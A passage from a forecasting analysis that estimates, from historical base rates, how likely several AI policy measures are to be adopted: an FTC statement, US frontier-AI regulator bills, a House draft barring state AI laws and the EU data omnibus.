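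Interior's rules are another reasonable reference class, since many of them were also simple to write. After 1975, 57 percent of Interior's proposals became final within a year. At that pace, roughly a quarter would already have been final by early December, so a proposal still pending then would have about a 43 percent chance of becoming final by the following July. Tripling the odds to account for presidential support raises that to 69 percent. The choice of reference class changes the forecast by seven points, less than the 26 or 27 points added by the adjustment for presidential support.

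The midterms barely affect this forecast. Congress does not choose the FTC's leaders, and Trump could veto an attempt to overturn the statement. O'Connell estimates that agencies withdraw about 22 percent more proposals after Congress changes hands, which would raise a 4 percent chance of withdrawal to only 5 percent.

If the FTC adopts the statement, it is more likely than a binding rule to keep its proposed scope, because the agency has less reason to build a record for a court. The Federal Register or the FTC's website will show whether the commission has adopted it. A forecaster can check whether the final statement is narrower by listing the kinds of state law that federal law overrides, according to the July proposal, and counting how many remain.

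#### The bills to regulate frontier AI

The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous AI models. Transformer reported that none had become law by December 4 and described the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft with one Republican supporter.

The starting rate for passage of a federal bill is at most 3.6 percent over a full two-year Congress, and these three proposals had only 29 days left. Congress passes many laws in its final weeks, but a new regulator is too contested to be added easily to one of them. An estimate of under 1 percent for the chance that any of the three passes is still generous.

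The sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, where Democrats will have gained strength from the midterms. The forecast for the end of 2027 therefore covers any bill that contains the policy, whatever its title. More Democratic votes make hearings and committee approval more likely, but they raise the chance of a law much less, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto whatever passes. The attention that frontier AI is getting justifies raising the estimate from the initial 3.6 percent to about 5 percent, but not much further unless the president endorses such a regulator. If he did, the estimate should be several times higher.

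The official record of Congress will settle both questions. The January question should require that both chambers pass the text by noon on January 3, because a president can sign a bill a few days after a Congress ends. A law that only requires companies to report on their models would not count toward the December question.

#### The House draft to bar state laws

A draft in the House of Representatives would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. Congress has already rejected similar ideas at least twice. If we take Nay's 3.6 percent as the prior, give it the weight of 10 cases, and add those two rejections as failures, the starting rate is 3 percent (0.36 out of 12).

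Supporters have a reason to hurry because they expect the midterms to produce a less helpful Congress. Their best chance is to attach the text to a bill that Congress must pass before January. But Senate Democrats have little reason to accept it in December, since they will be in a better position to refuse it the next month. The supporters' urgency and the Democrats' resistance roughly cancel out, and the short time left lowers the estimate to 2 percent.

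A different version could pass by the end of 2027 as part of a bargain in which Congress limits state laws and sets federal safety standards in return. That possibility accounts for most of the 5 percent. The same bargain could also make the forecast about a federal regulator come true, so the two forecasts are not independent. Multiplying their probabilities gives a 0.25 percent chance of both, which is far too low.

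The question's exact wording matters more here than for the other bills, because a law that bars state rules on developing models could leave Colorado's rules on using them in place. The question should count any federal law that stops states from enforcing rules on model development, even temporarily, but not an executive order, a court ruling, the FTC's statement or a law that only withholds money from states with AI rules.

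#### The EU's data omnibus

The European Commission's data omnibus, the companion to its AI omnibus, has been pending since November 2025. Among other changes, it would state that companies can often rely on their "legitimate interests", instead of asking for consent, to train AI on personal data.

By the end of 2027 the proposal will be 25 months old. EU laws take about 20 months on average, and the Commission withdraws roughly 11 percent of its proposals. If the other 89 percent eventually pass, with 15 percent of those passing within a year and 70 percent within 25 months, then about 56 percent of the proposals still pending after a year would pass by month 25. The 15 and 70 percent figures are assumptions, because the published figures are averages.

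National leaders want simpler digital rules, which should speed up the data omnibus, but it has no deadline like the one that sped up the AI omnibus. Adjusting for both leaves the estimate almost unchanged. Neither the AI omnibus nor the AI Act is a good substitute for the average. A forecaster who relied only on the AI omnibus would have expected the law by mid-2026, while one who relied only on the AI Act, which took 38 months, would not expect it until early 2029.

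The risk of withdrawal is low because 2027 falls in the middle of the Commission's term. The American midterms have no direct effect on the vote in Parliament or the Council.

If the law passes, it will probably limit the use of personal data more strictly than the Commission proposed, because Parliament and the Council tightened most of the main provisions of the AI omnibus, including the one on sensitive data. The estimates in the table imply a 64 percent chance of this (35 of 55). The EU's official journal will show whether the law has passed by the deadline. The limits should count as tighter if the final clause on AI training includes a condition that the proposal lacked, or if Parliament and the Council delete the clause and keep the existing law.
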